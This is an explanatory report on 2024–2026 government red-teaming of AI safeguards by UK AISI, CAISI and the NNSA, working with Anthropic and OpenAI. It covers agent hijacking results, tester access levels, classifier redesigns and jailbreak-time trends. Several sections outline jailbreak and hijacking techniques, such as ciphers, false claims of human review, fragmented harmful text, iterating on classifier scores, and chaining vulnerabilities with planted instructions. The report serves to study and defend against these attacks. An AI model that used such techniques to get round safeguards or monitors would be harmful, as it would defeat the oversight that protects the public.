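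Claude was among the best models at resisting AgentDojo's existing attacks and considerably better than its predecessor. Red-teamers from US AISI and UK AISI developed new attacks specifically for Claude. As in UK AISI's tests of May 2024, they designed the attacks on some tasks and tested them on others. The strongest existing attack had succeeded 11% of the time in the workspace setting, while the best new one succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, which they were not designed for.

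The model had not changed, so its apparent robustness depended heavily on which attacks the testers tried. A fixed test set understates risk because developers can prepare for known attacks, deliberately or not, while a real attacker looks for whatever still works. A low score on an old set may only mean that the set is out of date.

Counting a single attempt can understate the risk too. Across five malicious tasks, the average success rate rose from 57% after one attempt to 80% after 25. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one of 25 would almost always have succeeded. The lower figure suggests that some combinations of task and attack hardly ever worked, however often the researchers tried. An average doesn't show this variation, and it gives a harmless email the same weight as the theft of a user's files, so the researchers recommended reporting each task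 separately.

The researchers added new tests for running malicious programs, stealing data in bulk and sending personalised phishing emails, and they often got the agent to do all three. US AISI released the improved software in February 2025 as *AgentDojo-Inspect*, and the maintainers of the original framework adopted most of its corrections. The study used simulated accounts and expert attackers, so the 81% figure does not predict how often criminals would succeed against real users.

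Later research supports the case for adaptive tests. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek with an added defence against hijacking. Fixed attacks never succeeded, but adaptive ones did in 8.2% of cases. The defence also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed, with no attack under way, from 89.5% to 54.4%.

A year after the hijacking study, CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* described a public contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 models. They succeeded at least once against every model, though far more often against some than others. Attacks that had worked on the more robust models were likely to work on the weaker ones, but the reverse was not true. A test set built from successful attacks on older, weaker models will therefore tend to make a newer model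 look safer than it is.

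## 2025: how single tests became continuing work on safeguards

On 12 September 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each published an account of their work with UK AISI and CAISI. In the joint tests of late 2024, the two institutes had spent a short period, of undisclosed length, with a nearly finished model. In the newer work, government staff attacked safeguards that the companies were still building, reported the weaknesses, and then attacked the repaired versions.

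### From consultation to repeated testing

According to Anthropic, the work "began as initial consultations" and grew into an "ongoing partnership", with access to models at various stages of development. The company does not date these steps, and they overlapped. In the United States, the written agreements of August 2024 came before the first published test. In Britain, UK AISI had tested a Claude model by June 2024, eight months before the government signed its memorandum with the company. The joint pre-release tests took place in autumn 2024, and repeated rounds of testing and repair followed in 2025.

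UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before the institute changed its name, describes a testing procedure designed around launch dates. Staff planned the experiments and drafted the report before the model arrived, then ran automated tests for a few days. Surprising results led to one or two weeks of manual work, and a large jump in capability could add several more weeks with expert red-teamers.

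This suits capability tests better than safeguard tests. The most in-depth attacks on safeguards were in the slowest tier of tests, and a developer that learns of a design flaw a week before launch can do little more than patch it. The institute already thought it would be better to spread tests over a model's life, testing when the model surpassed rival models during training, after major updates, and after outside advances such as new software for running agents. It was also considering doing most of its testing on "proxy" models, which would be available earlier and resemble the model the company planned to release. It had not worked out how closely they needed to resemble it.

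In May 2025 UK AISI began red-teaming OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, and OpenAI says it did not tie the work to any one launch. The institute attacked a prototype, the company strengthened it, and the institute attacked again. OpenAI sometimes built a special test configuration in response to the institute's findings. This cycle continued through the July release of ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer on the user's behalf, and the August release of GPT-5. CAISI worked on the security of ChatGPT Agent. It used early access to learn how the system's parts fitted together, then attacked the released product.

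Both bodies tested successive versions of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which detect jailbreaks, before the company released Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. They continued to receive newer versions afterwards.

Anthropic and its government partners kept daily channels open during critical phases and held frequent technical sessions. OpenAI and UK AISI met as needed, about once a week. Both companies concluded that sustained work finds more than a single test. They have an interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible because getting past several layers of safeguards requires knowing how they interact, which outsiders need time to learn.

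Short pre-release tests continued. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that UK AISI had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released later that September. The short window probably hurt capability testing more than safeguard testing, because testers can apply what they know about a classifier from earlier models but cannot measure a new model's abilities until it exists. Some testers had earlier access. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute, in *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), that outside assessors had received early checkpoints (versions saved during development) of its o3 model, as well as the final candidates for launch.

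### What the testers received

Both companies supplied prototypes of their safeguards. If testers find that a prototype classifier misses a whole category of disguised requests, the developer can redesign it more easily than if it were already running in a product with millions of users.

Anthropic also provided models at every level of protection, from none to the full set, and OpenAI switched off selected defences during tests. This matters because layered defences hide one another's faults. If an input classifier blocks every harmful message, testers cannot tell whether the output classifier behind it works. Switching off the input classifier shows what would happen if someone got past it.

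The companies lent out helpful-only models too, which at Anthropic served both for scoring harmful answers and for measuring capabilities.

The written material was unusually detailed. Anthropic shared the architecture of its safeguards, weaknesses it already knew about, internal safeguards reports and its content policy, including specific prohibited requests and the criteria for judging answers. OpenAI shared its internal guidance on biological misuse. Testers can use design documents to decide where to attack, but they also need the policies to know what the developer is trying to block before they can count an attack as successful. For example, a model that explains how vaccines work has not failed, even if the explanation mentions a dangerous virus.

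Anthropic gave testers live classifier scores. A classifier typically computes a score for each message and blocks those above a threshold, but an ordinary user learns only whether a message got through. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and three wordings of the same request score 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60. The user sees three identical refusals, while a tester with the scores sees that the third wording nearly worked and starts from there. Testers can then improve the wording in small steps and automate the search.

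OpenAI gave UK AISI a different kind of feedback by letting it read the reasoning of those of its safety monitors that reason in text before reaching a judgement. A score shows how close an attack came to succeeding, and the reasoning may also indicate which feature of the message led the monitor to flag it.

Finally, OpenAI switched off account bans, which would have kept interrupting the testers. The testers could then see how well the technical layers worked without bans.

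UK AISI had asked for most of this in *Early lessons*: helpful-only models, the ability to turn safeguards on and off, and regular discussions with the staff who knew the system best. It had also asked to fine-tune models, which means training them further on examples it chose. Neither company's account mentions fine-tuning.

### The argument over how much access is enough

The academic case for deeper access predates these arrangements. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguished four main kinds:

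- Black-box access lets testers choose inputs and see outputs.
- Grey-box access adds limited information about the model's inner workings, such as the probabilities behind its choice of words.
- White-box access opens up the whole model, including its weights, the activations (the numbers passing through the network as it works) and the gradients, which show how a small change would affect the result.
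- Outside-the-box access covers code, documents, training data and the developer's own test results.

They object to relying on black-box tests, first because a model can receive so many possible inputs that testers can try only a tiny share, and their conclusions depend on which ones they think of. Testers also cannot study the parts of a system separately, so when a request fails they may not know whether the model refused or a filter stopped it. A developer that knows the test questions can adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

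An attacker with access to a model's gradients can calculate which changes to a prompt are most promising. Casper and colleagues point out that this method produced several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, even though both models were closed. Researchers computed the attacks on openly available models and found that they also worked on the closed ones.

In 2025 governments received documents and could test components separately, which answers two of the complaints in this argument, but neither company mentions sharing weights, activations or gradients. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) describes black-box access as the necessary minimum, with the advantages that it shows how the system would really behave and carries fewer risks than stronger access. The two positions are compatible, because a test through the public interface measures what an outsider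 can do today, while deeper access helps explain why they can do it and what to fix.

AEF-1, a 2025 standard for outside evaluations, called for "sufficient technical access". Charnock and colleagues observed that it did not describe when each method of access was necessary, and proposed three levels of access, each including everything in the one before.

| Level | What testers can do with the model | What the developer tells them | Time |
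|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Query it, including helpful-only versions; read its reasoning; switch classifiers on and off | Topics covered by or excluded from training data, instructions given to the model, design and performance of safeguards | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | Fine-tune it, change how it selects words, see the probabilities behind its choices, see classifier responses | Deployment settings and detailed methods of internal tests | At least 20 business days |
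| AL3 | Inspect and alter activations, use gradients, test the classifiers directly | Make-up of training data, full internal test reports, filter thresholds | More than 20 business days |

Charnock and colleagues cite the Anthropic and OpenAI collaborations as examples of AL2, which they call the current state of the art. The collaborations only partly match that level. Classifier scores belong there, but the companies don't mention fine-tuning or word probabilities in their accounts, and a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 is well short of the 20 business days given even for AL1. A single label can make access look more complete than it was. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that they had only public information, so the real access may have been deeper.

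Charnock and colleagues doubt that one kind of access can fully replace another, because some hidden flaws are very hard to find from outside, however much documentation the tester has. More recent evidence on whether testers can make up for limited access in other ways is somewhat more encouraging. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) varied three resources together: how many of a model's internal layers the auditor could see, how many queries the auditor could make, and the size of the neural network the auditor trained to analyse the results. They recorded the best performance they could achieve with each combination. Combinations with equal performance form a curve, and its slope shows, for example, how many extra queries make up for losing access to one layer.

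The trade-off between access to a model and queries or computing power depended on the task. Queries and computing power mattered more than access for estimating how differently a model treated two groups of people. Access was decisive for detecting whether a developer had substituted a false answer during an audit. In detecting lies by four large language models, the first layer of internal access was crucial and further layers added little. More access did not always help when the auditor faced kinds of lies absent from its training.

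None of these tasks was a safeguard test, and two of the three used small models that the researchers had trained themselves. The study weakens the assumption that more access is always worthwhile, but it doesn't show that classifier scores or design documents were unnecessary in 2025. The companies' accounts don't show whether these materials were needed either, because they don't compare teams that had them with teams that didn't.

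### The costs of deeper access

An attacker who obtained the testers' list of known weaknesses, the classifier scores and a finished jailbreak would have most of what they needed. Charnock and colleagues add that testers can sometimes work out details of a model's size and architecture from its word probabilities, which is a commercial risk. Staff who test several companies' systems might also unintentionally carry knowledge from one company to another.

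UK AISI divided its staff into groups with named members and limited each group to the information its role required. It gave each major developer and each pre-release test its own code name, so that a stray message would reveal less to people outside the team. Developers can add their own protections, such as keeping the model on their servers, issuing accounts that expire, logging everything testers do, or requiring them to work on site.

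Casper and colleagues argue that such measures could reduce the danger to roughly the level companies already accept from their own employees. They add that employees may pose the greater risk, because AI companies regularly recruit from one another. The comparison is fair for trade secrets but less reassuring for a helpful-only model, where a single leak could harm the public as well as the company.

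Outside testing can also go wrong without a leak. OpenAI has reported that its models reached the public internet after Irregular, a private company testing their hacking abilities, misconfigured an environment that was meant to be isolated. As models become better at hacking, testers' computers need their own protections.

Deep access takes staff time on both sides. OpenAI describes doing "bespoke work" so that UK AISI could customise its tests securely, and staff had to attend meetings, build configurations and repair faults. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one person to coordinate and adopting common standards to reduce the time spent negotiating terms. The burden may help explain why the most detailed accounts of such work in 2025 came from two large companies.

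Outsiders can also review a developer's tests, which takes fewer resources than running their own. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes such a review for gpt-oss, a model whose weights the company released. OpenAI wanted to know how dangerous the model could become if someone fine-tuned it for harm, and few outsiders had the computing power to repeat the experiment. Private assessors spent several weeks reviewing the methods and results, and OpenAI changed its fine-tuning process in response. Reviewers can catch mistakes, but they still depend on evidence the developer produced.

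The same document shows that the government's access was unusual. By default, OpenAI gives private assessors models that are ready or intended for public release. It shares helpful-only models and confidential information only when a test requires them. Some private evaluators first got nearly the same access as staff in autumn 2026.

Distorted results are the hardest drawback to judge. OpenAI acknowledges that real attackers would not have the monitor's reasoning, the design details or protection from bans, and that UK AISI could therefore find failures that would be much harder for malicious users to discover. This is a problem when someone uses the results to estimate how likely an attack is, but not when the aim is to repair the system.

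Guidance differs on how well resourced testers should be. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), a worked example of how a developer might argue that its safeguards are adequate, recommends giving testers at least the same resources as the novice attackers it expects. It also records how many harmful requests each tester fulfils against the time spent getting round the safeguards. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends matching the test to a defined adversary and warns that too large a budget can exaggerate how likely or severe a problem is.

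Giving testers generous access makes sense if the developer wants a cautious estimate. If well-equipped specialists need weeks to find an attack, a novice working alone will probably need longer. But if they find one in an afternoon using live scores, it is unclear how long they would have taken without the scores. To reduce this uncertainty, the developer can count the warnings an attack triggers while bans are disabled and estimate when a real account would have been closed.

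But a jailbreak that took privileged information to develop may still work for someone who copies it. Testing with deep access can therefore overstate how easily an attacker would discover a flaw without overstating the damage the flaw could do once the method became known.

### Both institutes become security bodies

This work grew while both governments were redefining their institutes' purposes. Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, announced the change from "safety" to "security" in the British institute's name at the Munich Security Conference in February 2025. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* describes a new criminal misuse team working with the Home Office, including on AI-made images of child sexual abuse, and closer ties with defence scientists and the National Cyber Security Centre.

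Kyle maintained that the institute's work "won't change", but Meyer (2025), in Fortune's *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, called the change significant. Kyle was largely right about safeguards, since the institute had tested for chemical, biological and hacking misuse from the beginning. He was less clearly right about its wider research. Before the name change, the institute had also studied whether AI could manipulate people's beliefs and whether its advice was safe, subjects that fit less comfortably under "security". Yet it did not abandon such questions. *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025) describes its new research programme with Google DeepMind in December 2025, which included the emotional effects of AI on users and its possible effects on the labour market.

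The American change, which the US Department of Commerce announced on 3 June 2025, went further. The new centre became industry's main point of contact in government for testing. It would lead unclassified tests, assess rival countries' AI systems and look for hidden malicious behaviour in them. The department also wanted it to resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. In an opinion article, Carvao (2025) described the change as a turn away from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and global competitiveness.

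That reading fits the new task list but not the joint work on safeguards, which expanded that summer. The work suited the new priorities because a flaw that lets someone misuse a model is also a security flaw in an American product. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) describes the centre's findings as helping to protect private companies from threats such as malicious hackers.

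### What Britain's memoranda added

Britain meanwhile set out its relationships with individual developers in public memoranda. The government signed one with the Canadian developer Cohere in June 2025, in addition to those with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. All four are voluntary, and some contain firmer commitments on UK AISI's work than others.

DSIT's memorandum with Anthropic states that the two sides "will continue" their research on capabilities and security risks and work together to reduce those risks. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Cohere on AI opportunities* (2025) is less firm, stating that cooperation "may include exploring" research with the institute, including on safeguards. DSIT and OpenAI used similar language in July, agreeing that they might set up a new programme for sharing technical information and develop safeguards together.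 By then UK AISI had been attacking OpenAI's biological safeguards for about two months, so the wording understated the cooperation already under way.

The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025) is more definite. The company will give priority access to its models and exchange information with the institute on security risks, economic effects and signs that AI progress is speeding up. Isaac and Larter describe this as a move from testing, which began in November 2023, to shared research. They say the company will also share proprietary data and ideas, and publish joint reports. One planned research subject, monitoring a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, could eventually produce new safeguards as well as tests of existing ones. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*, which announced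 agreements with both governments in May 2026, similarly argued that "one-off testing" was not enough.

The 2025 work was possible because testers had access to classifier scores and helpful-only models, and had bans switched off. None of the four British memoranda mentions these arrangements or sets a timetable for providing them. Anthropic refers to separate agreements with UK AISI and CAISI, but their terms are not public. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) found that developers usually grant non-public access through individually negotiated contracts that outsiders rarely see, and that developers can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of the assessments. A developer could therefore withdraw classifier scores or reinstate bans for testers without departing from the published memoranda.

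## 2025: what the government testers found and what developers changed

In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI described fixes that came out of their extended work with UK AISI and CAISI. Anthropic changed the classifiers that detect jailbreaks, and OpenAI fixed problems in ChatGPT Agent and its safeguards against biological misuse. Anthropic also worked with the agency responsible for the US nuclear stockpile to build a classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons.

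### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Constitutional Classifiers screen what users send to Claude and what Claude writes back. They are named after a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language that say what content is permitted and what is restricted. In one example from *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025), the rules permit explaining high-school chemistry but not purifying restricted chemicals.

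Anthropic uses AI to generate much of the training material for its classifiers. A helpful-only model writes questions in every category, then harmful and harmless answers to them. Software translates and rephrases this material and adds known jailbreaks, so that the classifiers learn to recognise the content in many forms. Anthropic then trains two language models on the results, an input classifier and an output classifier. The input classifier reads the user's message. After each token (a word or part of a word) that the main model writes, the output classifier estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system stops the answer.

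In automated tests, the classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. They also required 23.7% more computing and made Claude refuse an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic. UK AISI attacked prototypes before the first paper appeared in January 2025. Anthropic introduced the classifiers with Claude Opus 4 that May, and at first they covered only biological weapons, according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025).

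Anthropic gives five examples of weaknesses that government testers found, but doesn't say which institute found which. The testers used ciphers and false claims of human review, and split harmful text into innocent-looking fragments. They also built a system that automatically refined attacks and turned a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one. The most consequential finding was a universal jailbreak that encoded harmful exchanges in a way the standard checks missed.

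Anthropic patched the weakness to false claims of review and improved its detection of ciphers and fragments. In September it was still using the automatically refined jailbreak to strengthen the classifiers. It restructured the whole system in response to the encoded exchanges.

A patch trains a classifier to recognise a particular attack. In its May report, Anthropic described one method, in which a language model writes many variations on the attack and the company trains a classifier on them. Anthropic aimed to reinforce its classifiers against a new jailbreak within days to weeks. The method works well against attacks similar to the original and less well against unfamiliar ones.

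But retraining can't help a classifier that lacks the information it needs. The output classifier judged Claude's answer without the user's message, so even a well-trained one could miss an answer that looked harmless by itself but was dangerous when read with the message. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's solution, a single "exchange" classifier that reads the two together. This is probably the restructuring that the government testers prompted. The paper doesn't say so, but the weaknesses it describes closely match those in the September account, and its acknowledgments thank both institutes for attacking versions of the system.

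The exchange classifier was expensive to run, so Anthropic added a cheaper first check that reads everything and passes only suspicious exchanges to a second, more accurate classifier. In the final version, the first check is a probe, a simple formula applied to numbers that the main model already computes as it writes. When the probe's score is high enough, the second classifier scores the exchange too, and the system combines the two:

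final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Anthropic asked red-teamers to attack each version with eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In the table below, a serious flaw is an attack that got answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| Version | Serious flaws | Attempts | Flaws per 1,000 attempts | Running cost (first version = 100) |
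|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 150 |
| Two-stage exchange classifier | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 28 |
| Final version with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 3.5 |

The fall in cost is large and easy to measure. The gain in robustness is less certain because the red-teamers found so few flaws. The exchange classifier received about a quarter of the attempts on the first two versions. If those versions were equally weak and every attempt had the same chance of success, red-teamers would find two or fewer of the 15 flaws in the exchange classifier about one time in four by chance alone. A similar comparison between the first version and the final version, in which they found one flaw, gives a chance of about one in seven. The versions also protected different models, and Anthropic changed the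 questions and the payments between rounds.

Red-teamers found four jailbreaks that got answers to all eight questions on the oldest version, which took 27 hours each on average. They found only one on the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours. Some attacks also made Claude much less competent, so an attacker who gets past the classifiers may still receive bad advice. On a set of advanced science questions, Claude's accuracy fell from 74% to 49% under one attack and 32% under another.

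Anthropic also reports that its refusal rate on harmless queries fell by 87% from the original system, to 0.05% in a month-long trial on live traffic. Much of that drop came before the redesign, because the version with separate classifiers that Cunningham and colleagues used for comparison already had a refusal rate of only 0.073%.

Anthropic has not said publicly whether the institutes' earlier attacks still worked after the repairs. The results in the table come from red-teaming that the company organised. In a footnote, Cunningham and colleagues report that unnamed experts outside the company's bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, using automated tools and a lot of effort. No red-teamer had found a universal jailbreak for the final version when Anthropic described it.

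### ChatGPT Agent

OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent on 17 July 2025. It can operate a web browser, run code and read files from services the user connects, such as Google Drive. These abilities make it an attractive target for hijacking through planted instructions.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes how OpenAI trained the model to ignore planted instructions, added automated monitors, limited what the agent could download through its command line and had it ask the user before certain actions. The training did not stop every attack, so the other protections had to stop the rest. In OpenAI's tests of the visual browser, the model ignored irrelevant instructions 95% of the time but resisted only 67% of attempts to make it fetch and leak private data, compared with 75% for an earlier OpenAI browsing agent.

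CAISI found two new security vulnerabilities in the agent, according to OpenAI. In some circumstances, a skilled attacker could have remotely controlled the computer systems the agent could reach during a session and impersonated the user on other websites where they were logged in.

CAISI at first thought the vulnerabilities were useless to an attacker because other protections in the product blocked the way. It then got around those protections by combining the vulnerabilities with a hijacking attack. The complete attack worked about half the time. CAISI's staff used ChatGPT Agent itself to help find the vulnerabilities.

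OpenAI doesn't say how many attempts the 50% figure is based on. Even a much lower rate would have been serious, because someone who plants instructions on a public website can wait for many agents to read them.

OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of CAISI's report but doesn't say what it changed. The speed suggests that it corrected the ordinary software faults or updated its monitors, since retraining a model to resist hijacking would normally take longer. Either repair would stop this attack, but the model might still be as easy to hijack. OpenAI reports no retest by CAISI, and all the technical details come from the company.

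This case is good evidence that the government testers contributed something new. Several cybersecurity organisations had already tested the agent for hijacking before its release. A specialist in conventional software might have dismissed the two vulnerabilities as harmless, and someone who studied only the model's behaviour might never have looked for them. CAISI's team included people with both kinds of expertise.

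### OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse

OpenAI trained ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 to refuse to help with biological weapons and to avoid detailed, practical answers on biology that has both peaceful and harmful uses. Two other models monitor conversations: a fast classifier flags those about biology, and a slower reasoning model checks whether the flagged content is dangerous.

OpenAI's own tests show why it wanted several layers. The fast classifier caught 96% of biology-related content. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, including jailbreaks that had fooled an earlier version, the monitor caught 84% of the dangerous content, and about 35% of its alarms were false.

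UK AISI looked for universal jailbreaks, starting with an older model, o3, and an earlier set of safeguards. By the time OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent in July, the institute had completed four rounds of attack and repair and found seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of the product. OpenAI says the institute had submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports by the end of the summer.

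The institute also tested GPT-5 and found several jailbreaks that overcame the model's trained refusals without making its answers worse. OpenAI's monitor flagged the output of most of these jailbreaks, but one got past every layer of safeguards. OpenAI wrote in the GPT-5 system card that this attack "is being patched". CAISI tested the model's safeguards too, but OpenAI disclosed no findings from that work.

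OpenAI describes three kinds of repair:

- Engineers changed the product itself, for example by closing the configuration gaps that let content bypass moderation.
- They corrected faults in the way the system enforced OpenAI's policies.
- They gave some classifiers further training on particular weaknesses.

The first kind of fault can defeat a good classifier. Anthropic encountered a similar fault in its first large trial, when one participant seemed to have found a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues traced the result to a software error that let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had correctly flagged an answer.

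UK AISI's repeated rounds of testing make this the best-documented case of retesting in 2025, though OpenAI published few results from it. OpenAI says it patched all seven attacks from the first rounds and would send the institute the updated system. It also tested its improved monitors against a set of UK AISI's universal jailbreaks but gave no scores from before or after the improvements. In its September account, OpenAI doesn't say whether it finished patching the GPT-5 jailbreak that evaded every layer of safeguards.

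According to OpenAI, UK AISI considered the full moderation system "substantially strengthened" by the end of the collaboration. By then, finding a universal attack took sophisticated techniques, and the attempts triggered many warnings.

OpenAI had partly checked whether such warnings would lead to a ban by sending its red-teamers' traffic through the normal enforcement process for two days. The process queued every active red-teamer for human review, and staff banned their accounts. This shows that OpenAI could catch people who attacked persistently and made little effort to hide. A criminal might spread the work over several accounts, which OpenAI lists as a risk it tries to counter.

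Private testers got less far with GPT-5. The research organisation FAR.AI spent 80 hours on it in one week and found partial weaknesses, but no attack that evaded every layer of safeguards and still produced good answers. UK AISI had deeper access and months of experience with the safeguards. OpenAI doesn't say how many hours the institute spent, so it is unclear whether time, skill or access made the difference.

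### The nuclear classifier

The fourth case involves a different government tester, the US Department of Energy's National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA). In April 2024 it began red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet to see whether the model would reveal dangerous nuclear information, as Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment. The pilot was later extended to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and was due to run until February 2025.

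Anthropic did not disclose what the NNSA found, so outsiders can't tell whether Claude had a serious flaw or the agency mainly wanted protection against future models.

After a year of testing, the NNSA and Anthropic began building a safeguard together, though the agency could not share nuclear secrets with the company or see its users' conversations. According to Anthropic, the NNSA listed signs that distinguish worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy, and kept the list at a classification level that allowed sharing. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier, then used sample prompts from the agency to generate artificial test cases. The NNSA checked the classifier's scores against the correct labels, and Anthropic refined the classifier and repeated the process.

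The test set contained more than 300 artificial prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The classifier detected 94.8% of the harmful prompts and raised no false alarms, and 96.2% of its labels were correct overall.

The classifier's only errors were harmful prompts that it missed. These made up 3.8% of all labels and 5.2% of the harmful prompts, so about 73% of the test set was harmful (3.8 ÷ 5.2). In a set of 300, that is about 220 harmful prompts, of which the classifier missed 11 or 12, and only about 80 harmless ones. With no false alarms in 80 tries, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3 or 4%.

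False alarms matter much more in real use, where harmful conversations are rare. Suppose one in 1,000 conversations on nuclear subjects is harmful, and the classifier wrongly flags 1% of the others. Among 100,000 conversations, it would catch about 95 of the 100 harmful ones and raise about 1,000 false alarms. Although it would classify about 99% of all conversations correctly, more than nine in ten of its warnings would be wrong.

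The test was also fairly easy. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported that Anthropic used artificial prompts both to train the classifier and to test it, so the test prompts may have resembled the training prompts. Anthropic reports no detection rate for requests that attackers had disguised. The 94.8% figure therefore can't be compared with results from tests in which experts tried to evade a safeguard.

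By August 2025 the classifier was monitoring part of Claude's traffic as an experiment. When news from the Middle East led more people to discuss nuclear weapons, it wrongly flagged some conversations that were only about current events. A second tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly identified them as harmless. The classifier also flagged harmful prompts that Anthropic's own red-teamers, unaware it was running, sent in a routine exercise. Anthropic published no counts of flags, false alarms or real attempts at misuse.

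Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, has a background in nuclear safety and regards Anthropic's promise about nuclear weapons as security theatre. She argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, the classifier has nothing to protect. Her argument is strong if the danger is that Claude will reveal a secret, but weaker if the danger is that Claude will help someone organise and apply public information. The classifier could also identify users seeking such help, whatever Claude knows. The NNSA's findings might show which danger was real, but they remain secret.

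Anthropic planned to share its method with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum.

### How reliable the accounts are

Almost everything the public knows about these four cases comes from the companies. They had an interest in showing that voluntary testing works, but they also reported unflattering facts. OpenAI disclosed that one attack on GPT-5 still got past every safeguard, and Anthropic disclosed that outside experts had broken its two-stage classifier. The documents are also consistent with each other. For example, OpenAI's July count of seven universal attacks is consistent with its later count of more than a dozen reports.

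The two institutes gave the companies' accounts some support. UK AISI welcomed the accounts on the day they were published and confirmed that it had received in-depth access, including non-public tools and details of safeguards. Two weeks later, NIST wrote that the companies had described "concrete security improvements made as a result of CAISI's research and evaluations". It is unlikely that both bodies would have endorsed accounts they knew to be false. But they referred readers to the companies' posts for the details and added no findings of their own, so their statements do not show that the repairs worked. The public learned of UK AISI's favourable judgement of OpenAI's safeguards from OpenAI's description of it.

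The companies also chose which examples to describe. Anthropic doesn't say how many vulnerabilities the institutes found. OpenAI says that some reports led to each kind of repair, but doesn't say how many did or whether any reports led to no repair. Outsiders therefore can't work out what share of the flaws the companies fixed.

Some secrecy is justified, because a full description of an attack would help people repeat it. That reason doesn't justify withholding the number of flaws, their severity, how long each repair took or whether the original attack failed afterwards. Of the three cases with disclosed flaws, only the ChatGPT Agent case includes a repair time, and none includes results from the government testers before and after the repair. UK AISI did later report in its own name, in its review of trends, that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested.

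It is also hard to tell which improvements depended on government testing. The ChatGPT Agent repair is the clearest case, since OpenAI fixed specific flaws as soon as CAISI reported them. Anthropic's redesign is less clear, because the company credits the government testers with prompting it but was also running a bug bounty on the same classifiers. The general improvements to OpenAI's biological safeguards are the hardest to attribute, because OpenAI supplemented UK AISI's work with more than 5,000 hours of other testing and hasn't said which testers prompted which improvements.

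## Late 2025 to 2026: have tested safeguards become harder to break?

Fixing individual flaws doesn't necessarily make a safeguard hard to break, because attackers may find new ones just as fast. UK AISI's main measure is therefore how long its own expert red-teamers need to find a universal jailbreak. By that measure, some safeguards against biological misuse became much harder to break between 2024 and 2025, while many other safeguards improved little.

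### From ten minutes to seven hours

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published on 18 December 2025, draws on two years of research on more than 30 AI systems. In the safeguard tests, an expert looks for a single method that makes a model comply with a high proportion of the harmful requests its developer has trained it to refuse, and the institute records how long this takes.

The report's main example compares tests for biological misuse on two leading systems released six months apart. On the earlier system, the expert took ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness. On the later one, no public weakness worked, and the expert spent more than seven hours developing a new jailbreak. That is at least 42 times as long, which the institute rounds to 40. The two attacks worked about equally well.

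The ratio is only approximate. If the first attack took 15 minutes, the ratio would be 28, and if it took five, the ratio would be 84. The ratio also combines two achievements, blocking attacks that people can look up and making new ones hard to invent. If the first system had resisted that one public attack, breaking it might have taken hours too. Blocking known attacks is still valuable, since an amateur would probably try those first.

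In the press release *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, UK government ministers presented the result as a "roughly 40-fold improvement" between "model generations". But the institute does not name the two systems or say that they came from the same company. Safeguards varied widely between companies even at a single date. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on 1 December 2025, UK AISI red-teamer Davies (2025) said that some companies' latest models took about 30 minutes to break, while others' took about five hours. If the earlier system came from a company with weaker defences, part of the 40-fold difference reflects differences between companies rather than change over time.

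Davies called attack time "a pretty rough metric" and said his team was working on better ones. Attack time depends on the attacker's skill, and UK AISI expects a novice to take far longer than its experts did. The experts also improve with practice, so a safeguard of constant strength should take them less time to break each year. A rise in attack time may therefore understate how much safeguards have improved.

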